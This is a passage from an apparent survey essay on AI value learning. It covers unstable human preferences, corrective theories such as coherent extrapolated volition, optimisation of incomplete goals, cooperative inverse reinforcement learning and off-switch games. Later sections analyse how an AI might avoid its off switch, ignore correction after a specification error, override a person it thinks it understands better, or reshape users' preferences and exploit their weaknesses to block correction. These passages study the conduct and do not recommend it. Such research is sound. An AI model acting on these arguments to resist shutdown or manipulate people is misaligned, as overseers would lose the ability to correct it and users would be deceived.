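Some preferences in these experiments were consistent. More than 95% of the business students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, whatever their social security number. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the order of similar products made sense.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with common goods in 2012, the irrelevant number had very little effect on what people would pay for them, and it had none on what they would pay for simple lotteries.

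Lichtenstein and Slovic used bets worth almost the same on average. If one bet in a pair had paid $100 for certain, the students would surely have chosen it and priced it higher. The way someone asks a question probably matters most when the options are close or unfamiliar. This fits Hollen's finding that the values people rank very high or very low keep their place better than those in between. A machine can therefore be confident that people do not want scorpions in their bedrooms, but it should be much less confident about robot tigers. A superintelligence could present people with many equally unfamiliar choices.

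Some choices may stay unsettled however long a person thinks about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. One way to detect a gap is to improve one option slightly. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving would decide the matter, but someone who cannot compare security with freedom would still be undecided.

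A single utility function cannot represent a gap, because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger. A machine could instead give each option a range of values, or keep separate scores for security and freedom. Some decision theorists argue that a rational person must fill such gaps, because a trader could exploit anyone who has them, as in the example of the two bets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can protect themselves by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

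### Are values real enough to learn?

A more radical sceptic would argue that human values do not exist as something a machine could learn, and that "values" is just a convenient word for patterns in behaviour. A mountain with three summits can correctly be called one mountain or three. Several lists of values might likewise describe a person's past equally well but give different predictions of what the person would want in new circumstances. Nobody has found a part of the brain that stores values as separate items, and people's circumstances often predict their actions better than their declared values do.

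In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson showed how much behaviour can depend on circumstances. They sent theology students to another building to give a talk, along a route where a man sat slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered him help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett later concluded that the correlation between a person's traits or past behaviour and their behaviour in a new situation is no more than about 0.3.

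The best reply is that a description can be right or wrong even if it matches no separate object in the brain. A map that shows a lake at the summit is wrong even if the observers disagree about the number of mountains. Similarly, it would be wrong on any reasonable account of values to say that de Font-Reaulx wants a scorpion in his bedroom. The theology students may also have had stable but conflicting values, since those who hurried past the man had an audience waiting.

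The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single action is a small sample. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein showed that people's behaviour is much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. If single actions correlate at 0.3, a standard formula implies that the average of twenty actions will correlate at about 0.9 with the average of another twenty.

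Muehlhauser and Helm offer a more speculative reason for optimism. The brain has at least two systems for valuing actions, one that repeats actions that were rewarded before and one that predicts their likely consequences. If people's choices are inconsistent because these systems compete, the second system might contain a consistent, hidden utility function that researchers could extract. Preference reversals cast doubt on this idea, because a student who names a price for a bet is presumably thinking about its consequences, but the price still conflicts with the student's choice.

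The radical sceptic therefore seems wrong about ordinary cases. The mountain comparison is more convincing for unusual ones, such as whether people would want a machine to copy their minds into a computer. Descriptions of a person that match on scorpions could easily differ on mind copying.

### Correcting what a person wants

Some philosophers identify people's values with what those people would want after some kind of correction. If the correction removed inconsistencies and mistakes, it would matter less that present preferences are unsettled.

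Suppose Ingrid is working hard to get into medical school. She believes that her father, who died when she was young, hoped she would become a doctor. In a letter she has never seen, he wrote that he hoped she would keep playing the violin. Her behaviour clearly shows that she wants to study medicine, but her desire is based on a false belief.

According to the ideal preference theories that Muehlhauser and Helm recommend, what matters is what Ingrid would want if she knew the facts. But what she would want may depend on how she learns them. If she read the letter tonight, she might go back to the violin. If she read it after two happy years at medical school, she might be touched by it and carry on with medicine. She knows the facts in both cases, and nothing she has done so far shows which reaction should count.

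The designers also have to decide which beliefs are false. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine one person who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah, and suggest that their desires might become more alike if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. A Christian or Muslim designer would correct their beliefs differently, and observing the two people's behaviour would not show which designer was right.

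Another approach relies on second-order desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1971. These are desires about one's own desires. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine could give priority to the desires people want to have. Suppose Ingrid wishes she cared less about her father's approval. This wish counts against her reason for studying medicine, but also against giving up medicine because of his letter.

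Her second-order desire may also rest on a mistake, for example if a friend has persuaded her that only weak people care what their parents think. The machine might then look for a third-order desire to judge the second-order one, and there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt thought that people can end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires. But Ingrid may already have done this with her desire to pursue medicine, without knowing about the letter.

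A third method, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, is to adjust one's general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Once Ingrid has read the letter, she can no longer believe both that she should do what her father hoped and that she should study medicine. She can make her views consistent by giving up either medicine or the principle, and the method does not determine which she should give up.

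Consistency does not guarantee decent values either. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen admits that philosophers disagree about what coherence involves, but he thinks it explains how people can learn what they ultimately want. This seems impossible at first, because if someone judged their final goals by some standard, meeting that standard would appear to be their real final goal.

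Petersen's solution is that people start with vague goals and make them more precise, guided by how well their beliefs and desires fit together. Ingrid might start out wanting to do something worthwhile with her life, and discover through experience what she counts as worthwhile. If this is right, a machine that examined her at nineteen would find the vague goal, but it might find no fact about which precise version she would later reach.

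Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies several corrections at once, to humanity as a whole. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become the kind of people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that converged. Muehlhauser and Helm consider the condition about growing up together especially vulnerable. Ingrid, for example, might have become one person if she had grown up further among musicians and another among doctors.

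Yudkowsky adds that the machine should extrapolate in the way people wish. This could let Ingrid choose how the machine corrects her. But she might want it to follow the advice her father would have given, and her idea of that advice depends on the belief that needs correcting.

The convergence requirement is the most useful part of the proposal because it allows for there being no single answer. If some reasonable extrapolations lead Ingrid to medicine and others lead her to music, the machine has no basis for pushing her towards either. Nobody knows how many important wishes would converge. Muehlhauser and Helm list this among the open questions, along with whose values to include and whether a machine could run the extrapolation without causing unacceptable harm.

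A machine that had Ingrid's complete policy could predict where each of these procedures would lead her, but it would need a normative assumption to choose between them.

### Serving a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that help people across many areas of life. They suggest thinking of a decision as three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as usefulness or beauty, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decides what to do. A machine that records only that Ingrid prefers medicine to music has no record that her father is a factor, so it cannot infer what the letter would change.

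A machine could deal with the letter by considering what Ingrid would want if she had read it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a partial solution, but argue that people's values also change for reasons other than learning facts. Ingrid might be glad she chose music after ten years in an orchestra, or just as glad she chose medicine after ten years in a hospital, and neither version of her need be better informed. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, even when the cause is oppression or addiction, and a machine that serves people's current preferences may end up changing them.

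Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good general-purpose assistant would not assume it knew what Ingrid wanted. It would help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option was better, and would leave her free to change her mind. It might also refuse if she asked it to harm someone else.

Developers already train chatbots partly by having people compare answers. They usually describe this as learning human preferences, but the people are mostly judging which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would want for themselves.

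This approach would probably serve Ingrid well, but it does not remove the need to infer values. A good assistant respects the values of the person it is helping, so it has to know something about those values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it would still have to learn each user's preferences. People's ideas of a good assistant may also be unsettled and depend on how someone asks about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for an assistant. This may be fair, but the participants would then be partly deciding the standards, not just discovering them.

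The approach is also harder to apply to decisions that affect everyone. An assistant can let Ingrid choose her own career, but a machine that could cure most diseases at a small risk to tigers could not let each person choose separately, because everyone would live with the same result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems with different roles to a single system that optimises for all of humanity. A single machine would then make fewer such decisions, but somebody would still have to make them.

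### Looking for values in evolution

Another recent proposal, the essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines "human values" scientifically, as the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes. Its examples include a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F, and a sense of fairness that helps people live in groups. An advanced AI could investigate these adaptations as it would any other part of biology. Evolutionary theory also helps explain when people's desires will harm them. For example, a love of sugar and fat was useful to hunter-gatherers but now contributes to diabetes and heart attacks.

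The author does not expect evolution to settle every question. Evolved intuitions provide only a partial ordering, ranking some outcomes but not others. They clearly rule out killing all humans, but they do not determine exactly how a society should balance individual rights against group cohesion. In Ingrid's case, evolutionary psychology might explain why she cares about her father's wishes, but it would hardly settle whether she should become a doctor or a violinist.

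One reader objected that human values conflict, and that evolution probably led people to favour their own tribe over humanity as a whole. The author agreed that this was true on the African savannah but argued that people in a connected, nuclear-armed world should treat the whole species as their tribe. This may be excellent advice, but it corrects an evolved tendency. The author also considers the ability to reflect on one's values and change them to be an adaptation, but that ability does not determine which changes to make.

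Another reader saw the proposal more as a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition than as an alternative to it, and the author partly agreed. When an evolved desire does serious harm in modern conditions, the author appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". The proposal therefore still needs a way to choose a correction procedure. The author also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, which is a practical difficulty for the proposal.

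### Which standard of correctness survives

It is possible to predict people's choices accurately even if they have no settled values, because people can make up preferences on the spot in predictable ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, expected the preference reversals before they ran their experiment.

A machine could also still describe people's psychology accurately, as long as it did not claim more precision than there is. Suppose one of the business students would have offered $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one. A machine that reported a value of $36 would be presenting the midpoint of two offers as a fact about the student. An accurate machine would report that the student had no fixed price and describe what raised or lowered the offers.

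The endorsement standard changes most. It requires that an informed person would accept the machine serving them according to its inference, and the person may now accept several different inferences, depending on how they became informed. The standard can still rule out many actions. Ingrid will not want a machine to let her hands be injured, no matter how she learns about the letter, because she would need them as a surgeon or a violinist. She would probably also welcome help paying for whichever training she chose.

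A machine could therefore act on whatever Ingrid would accept under every reasonable way of informing her, and leave other decisions to her. Its designers would have to make a normative assumption about which ways were reasonable, but they would not have to agree on which was best. For instance, they could all rule out drugging her and still disagree about when she should see the letter.

Endorsement is therefore only a partial standard, but it is the most important one for deciding how the machine should act. It works best where a person can make the decisions it leaves open. If people have no settled view about how much risk to tigers is acceptable for the sake of curing diseases, the machine cannot avoid the issue by doing nothing, because people would die of diseases it could have cured. Someone would have to choose, even though no correct answer existed beforehand.

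## What happens when a powerful system acts on a wrong inference

A machine that had inferred only that Tomas values exercise would have predicted his attendance at the running club perfectly, because every session gave him both exercise and company. But a machine that plans his week for him searches for the schedule that scores highest on the values it has inferred, and nothing in that search protects anything else, such as company.

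### Optimising an incomplete set of values

Suppose the machine can divide Tomas's ten free hours a week between exercise, *x*, and company, *y*, and the true value of a week to him is ln *x* + ln *y*. With logarithms, each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before, and having almost no exercise or almost no company is very bad. The machine has inferred only that he values exercise, so it maximises ln *x*.

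| Hours of exercise | Hours of company | Value the machine calculates | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Increasing Tomas's exercise from 9 to 9.99 hours a week raises the machine's score by only 0.1 but lowers the true value by 4.5. A weak machine might stop at 9 hours, while a more capable one that started with the same mistake about his values would continue until he had 36 seconds of company a week.

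Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a machine whose goal includes some, but not all, of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. They also assumed, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes the world bad. They proved that under these fairly general conditions, a machine that fully optimises the incomplete goal can cause harm of any severity if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

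Among all the states of the world that the person would find acceptable, there is one that the machine's goal ranks highest. Even from that state, the machine can raise its score by taking a little from an attribute the goal omits and using it to increase one the goal includes. The highest-scoring state overall must therefore be unacceptable to the person, whatever method the machine uses to optimise.

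Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer tells the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the machine shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so anyone who checked the results early would see a real improvement. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

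A goal that leaves nothing out can still go wrong if it treats a means as slightly valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can have severe consequences. Suppose someone is saving for a journey that is worth 100 to them and that they can make only once every hundred days, for an average of 1 a day. If the machine managing their money wrongly assigns a value of 5 to each day the savings stay in the account, it will never release the money for the journey. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which often cannot tell from behaviour whether someone wants a thing for its own sake.

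### When a missing value survives

If Tomas could exercise and see his friends in the same hour, the machine would not have to cut company to increase exercise. Guaranteeing him at least one hour of company would also help, because a machine that maximised exercise could then not push the true value below 2.2.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes three forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it. In the strong form, the true goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. In the weak form, the goal stays some distance below its maximum. In the benign form, the measure remains informative and the goal reaches its maximum, so optimising an imperfect measure isn't always harmful.

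Another option is to limit how far the machine optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals for doing this. With seven hours of exercise and three of company, Tomas would lose less than 0.2 compared with the best week. But a designer who did not know about the missing value would not know where to set the limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two further remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every attribute omitted from its goal at its present level, so any gain in its score is a gain for the person. In the second, the person revises the machine's goal at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to them then. This brings steady improvement as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two can lead to the best possible state.

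Revising a machine's goal and having it hold other things constant are both harder when people cannot report the values at stake. Nobody can add a value they are unaware of to a revised goal, and a machine cannot deliberately hold constant something it does not represent. It could follow a general rule of changing as little as possible, but curing most diseases would require changing a great deal.

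### Keeping the machine uncertain

The best-known remedy is for the machine to treat its account of a person's values as provisional and keep looking to the person for correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this idea mathematically as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot does best by finding out.

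The human also has a reason to teach. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Someone who wants tea has to boil the kettle, while someone who wants coffee is equally happy to boil the kettle or use the coffee machine. If the person boils the kettle, the probability that they want tea rises to two-thirds. Knowing that the person was perfectly rational would not raise it further, because boiling the kettle is rational in both cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit, which it calls an inference ceiling. The person can get past it by taking out a teabag first, even if that is slightly less convenient, provided the robot recognises the action as a hint.

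Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games are difficult to solve because the robot has to consider everything the human might want and how the human would show it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

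Teaching only helps with values the teacher knows they hold. Priya, who runs every committee she joins but says influence doesn't matter to her, would not think to teach a machine that it does. If the machine assumed she was a good teacher, it might even take the fact that she never mentioned influence as evidence that she didn't care about it.

### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked when an uncertain machine would let a person turn it off. In the game, the machine can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to approve it or press the off switch. Switching off is worth 0.

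Suppose a machine is deciding whether to sell Miriam's car. It estimates a 70% chance that the sale is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Selling immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Asking Miriam first is worth 7 if she always judges correctly, because she will approve a good sale and stop a bad one. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking her is still worth 5.7.

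| Machine's confidence that the sale is good | Sell immediately | Wait, if Miriam is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which waiting does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

When the machine expects a plan to be good overall, deferring pays if the harm the person would prevent by stopping bad plans is greater than the benefit they would lose by stopping good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for a machine whose uncertainty about a plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

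σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × P(correction)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving the plan rises with its value, and P(correction) is the probability that they overrule the machine's best guess. The machine therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when the person's decisions depend more on the plan's real value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's decision would depend very little on how well the car was driving.

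Later papers extend the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the machine uses it to estimate what they want. If the person is not fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about that estimate.

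Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty about human values makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

### A machine that has finished learning

As a machine learns, it moves down the table, from 70% confidence to 99% and beyond, and has less reason to defer. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports the same trend in simulations where a robot learned a person's preferences from their orders. The robot obeyed less and less, until it followed an order only if that order was the best one the person could have given.

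If the machine has learned correctly, acting without waiting is an advantage. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of an imperfect person can do better for that person than a robot that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. If the machine knows what Miriam wants and acts without waiting for her, she loses only the chance to decide for herself, to the extent that she values it.

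But a machine can stop learning before it has found the truth. In the off-switch game, deferring to a person is worthwhile because their response gives the machine information. A superintelligence that knew Miriam's complete policy could already predict whether she would approve the sale, so it would learn nothing from her answer. It might still be uncertain about her values, because many reward functions are compatible with her policy, but asking her would not reduce that uncertainty. The argument from the off-switch game would then give it no reason to wait.

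Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If the machine has other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

One reply is to require a system to defer whether or not it is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes rewarding an assistant directly for keeping its off switch within reach. It proves that, in a single decision, the assistant will wait and preserve the switch even where simply maximising expected reward would lead it to do otherwise. The assistant must also communicate truthfully, so that it has no incentive to trick people into switching it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly proposes making preferences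 about shutdown independent of preferences about the task.

A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 shows what such designs have to avoid. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that it applies to agents that have consistent preferences and care only about the results of tampering with their off switch, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent its own shutdown if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and cause its own shutdown if it prefers the outcome in which it is off. The theorem does not cover an agent that objects to tampering in itself, which is roughly what a reward for preserving the switch is meant to produce.

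This reply seems stronger than relying on uncertainty alone, because it works even when the machine is confident. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that responding to human control and benefiting people are logically independent, so a machine can let people switch it off at any time and still harm them until they do.

### A machine that has ruled out the truth

A learning machine can only consider the possibilities its designers allowed for. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make a machine ignore correction. In his example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants, while a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates 54 instead of −50.

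A machine with this error estimates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54, so it ranks the plan above the safe alternative whatever the person wants. An order to shut down may lead it to conclude that the value is 54, which only makes the plan look better. In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and the plan is harmful, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum reward of 2, the average would be −0.6.

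Hard-coding the machine to obey the off switch solves the problem in this example. The person can ask for the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it ignores the request, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid any situation where the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not reliably help. A large bonus makes it shut down when nothing is wrong, and a bonus that exactly compensates for the lost reward fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

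Leaving a value out of the machine's model has a similar effect. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, if Tomas asks to swap a long run for a short one with the club, a machine that knows only that he values exercise will think he has made a mistake. Extra features that the person does not care about did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually learned the right preferences.

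Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err towards including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If the model often cannot, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve results for robots with missing features, and it did not worsen results for the other robots in the long run.

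Carey points out that this test can fail too. Suppose a machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. Because the person always chooses that action, the machine predicts the choice perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad version. A machine that did not distinguish living tigers from robot copies could make the same mistake. It would observe that people protect tigers, correctly predict that they would keep doing so, and replace the tigers with robots.

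Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He considers this feasible but does not provide a design. The module would be a useful last resort because engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a complete theory of human values.

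*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic problem. A machine in an assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and is uncertain about which one it is. Someone who cannot compare political freedom with material security may have no single utility function, in which case the machine would keep looking for the right one among candidates that are all wrong. Designers could make the machine's model allow for unsettled values, but they would also have to specify what the machine should do when it found them.

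### A person who cannot object

The off switch protects people's values only if they press it when those values are under threat. Suppose a machine offers to take over Priya's committees. This would save her time worth 5 to her but take away influence worth 8, so the offer is worth −3. Priya does not know that she values influence, so she considers only the time saved and approves.

If the machine assumes that she judges correctly, her approval makes it confident that the plan is good. Not asking would have been better, because the machine would have remained uncertain. More questions of the same kind would not help, because she would leave influence out of her answer every time.

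However, people can notice that something is wrong without knowing why. If the machine runs the committees for three months, Priya may feel restless and want her old role back. Her veto would then protect a value she still could not name. This is a good reason for a machine to introduce changes gradually and keep them reversible, and it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that regular revision works when the machine moves slowly. Noticing helps less when a change cannot be undone, or when a loss is so slow that nobody connects it with its cause.

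The machine could also model Priya as someone who may not know all her own values. It would then treat her approval as evidence about time but not about influence. But the same model gives the machine a reason to disregard her objections, since she might refuse something that would satisfy a motive she doesn't know she has. If the machine believed it understood her better than she understood herself, it could ignore her altogether.

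An asymmetric rule would avoid this. The machine could treat her refusal as final but her approval as only one condition for going ahead. It would also have to check whether the plan threatened anything her behaviour suggested she might care about. Such a rule would block some plans she would have been glad of later. It also gives no guidance when doing nothing is itself harmful, as when the machine could provide a cure for most diseases.

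People may also lack information about the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid the off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each can see something the other cannot. For example, the machine may have seen a safety report showing that a plan would be beneficial. Without the report, a rational person might expect the plan to do harm and press the switch. If the machine cannot show them the report, it serves them better by acting before they can switch it off. A human supervisor of a superintelligence would often be in this position, and would have no easy way to tell a machine with good private evidence from one that was wrong.

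### Changing people to fit the inference

If a machine is wrong about what a person values, it can make its inference correct by changing the person's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they let the reward function change over time, partly in response to the machine's actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up his ratings and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have a similar incentive, because each click reflects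 what the user wants when they click.

Changing whose judgement counts does not remove the difficulty:

| Whose judgement the machine serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
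| That of every person Bob could become | Nothing, unless all of them would prefer its help to its absence |

Serving someone's initial values can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that acted only on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

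Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Making the system short-sighted does not solve the problem either. It removes some incentives to manipulate people over a long period, but clickbait can succeed in a single step, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for the trust that clickbait loses.

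The mathematics also does not show which changes are bad. If the system gave Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, his ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy case, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Deciding which kind of influence is legitimate requires a normative assumption.

When a machine's actions change what people want, its wrong inferences become very hard to detect. Suppose a machine wrongly concludes that Tomas does not care about company, and arranges his life accordingly. After several years alone, he may have lost touch with his friends and stopped missing them. The machine would then predict his choices accurately, describe his motives correctly, and have his sincere approval. Anyone who wanted to check the original inference would need evidence of his values from before the machine began to act.

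*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn each user's preferences, but warns that knowing a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses would also allow a system to manipulate that user. The paper calls it "preference laundering" when long interaction turns the system's own objectives into the user's preferences, so that the system appears to be serving the user.

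*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Designers would compare the preferences a person is likely to develop with the system to those they would develop under some baseline, and keep the difference small. If the person would choose conspiracy videos 10% of the time under the baseline and 40% of the time with the system, the system may have gone too far. This would catch Bob's conversion without forbidding all influence. But designers still have to choose the baseline, and a limit on the size of a change does not distinguish piano lessons from conspiracy theories. Where preferences are hidden, designers would instead compare people's choices in a fixed situation, so they could miss the loss of a value that those choices did not involve.

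### Learning people's weaknesses before their values

To separate what people want from their mistakes, a machine has to learn something about those mistakes. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that this knowledge is more dangerous than knowledge of people's values. A system with its own goals that knows only what people want has to offer them something they want in return for their cooperation, while one that knows only their weaknesses can get it without giving them anything. Knowing people's complete policy also gives a system power, because it can predict how they will react to whatever it does.

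They tested the argument on a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and earns a reward whenever the user watches to the end. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five concern irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is:

P(finish) = exp(−*d*² − *k*²)

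Here *d* measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and *k* measures how far it is from their weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching is 10 − 100*d*², which depends only on *d*. Doing something else gives a benefit of 0.

Suppose one video has a *d*² of 0.12 and matches the user's weaknesses exactly, while another has a *d*² of 0.05 and a *k*² of 0.3. The user has an 89% chance of finishing the first and a 70% chance of finishing the second. The system will recommend the first, although it is worth −2 to the user and the second is worth 5.

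In a simulation with 150 users, a system that had information on both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. When a system simply chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46% of its videos, but the average benefit was about 3.

Among the systems whose goal was to get videos watched, the one that began with knowledge of users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their weaknesses. The one that began with knowledge of their weaknesses started out worst and improved as it learned their preferences. Both moved towards the same result of −2.4. The order of learning therefore mattered for a while, but in the long run the harm came from the goal of getting videos watched rather than benefiting the user.

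The order could still matter for a system under development. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to add normative assumptions gradually, testing and correcting the system as they go. Until they finish, its goals are partly wrong, and a system that already understood people's weaknesses could exploit those weaknesses to prevent further corrections.

They conclude that a machine should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then working out values from behaviour. This is sensible when people can say what they want. When someone cannot report a value, a machine mostly cannot learn it directly and has to look for it in their behaviour. To find out that Priya cares about influence, the machine would have to learn when she gives in to pressure and which of her beliefs about herself are wrong. It could use the same knowledge to talk her into almost anything.

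## Whether greater intelligence removes the obstacles

A superintelligence would be better than any person at noticing when Priya gives in to pressure, or at working out how Ingrid would react to her father's letter. An optimist can argue from this ability to knowledge of values:

1. A superintelligence will predict people's behaviour extremely well.
2. Nothing can predict behaviour that well without representing what people value.
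3. So a superintelligence will know what people value.

If the argument is sound, the obstacles to value learning come from the limits of present methods, and greater intelligence will remove them.

### From prediction to knowledge of values

A superintelligence could plausibly predict people's behaviour extremely well in familiar circumstances. This is less certain for circumstances that were rare or absent in the record, because Bellot and colleagues showed that past behaviour reveals least about these, and a superintelligence would create many of them. But we can assume extremely good prediction for the sake of argument, as in the thought experiment in *What is ambitious value learning?*, where the machine has a person's complete policy (what they would do in every situation).

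The claim that prediction requires representing values is harder to assess. A table of every move the chess novice would make in every position would predict her play perfectly without representing any goal. No real machine could store such a table for a whole human life, so it would have to look for patterns, and "she wants to win" summarises many moves. Dragan (2024) makes a similar point about language models in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. A model that learns to predict what people do next may learn to infer their goals and plan towards them, because goals explain much of human behaviour. Dragan also allows that a model might learn a collection of rules of thumb instead.

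Some of the best predictors of behaviour are circumstances rather than values. Among the theology students who passed a man slumped in a doorway, those who were late were much less likely to stop. A machine could predict much of their behaviour from whether they were late, without representing how much any of them cared about the man.

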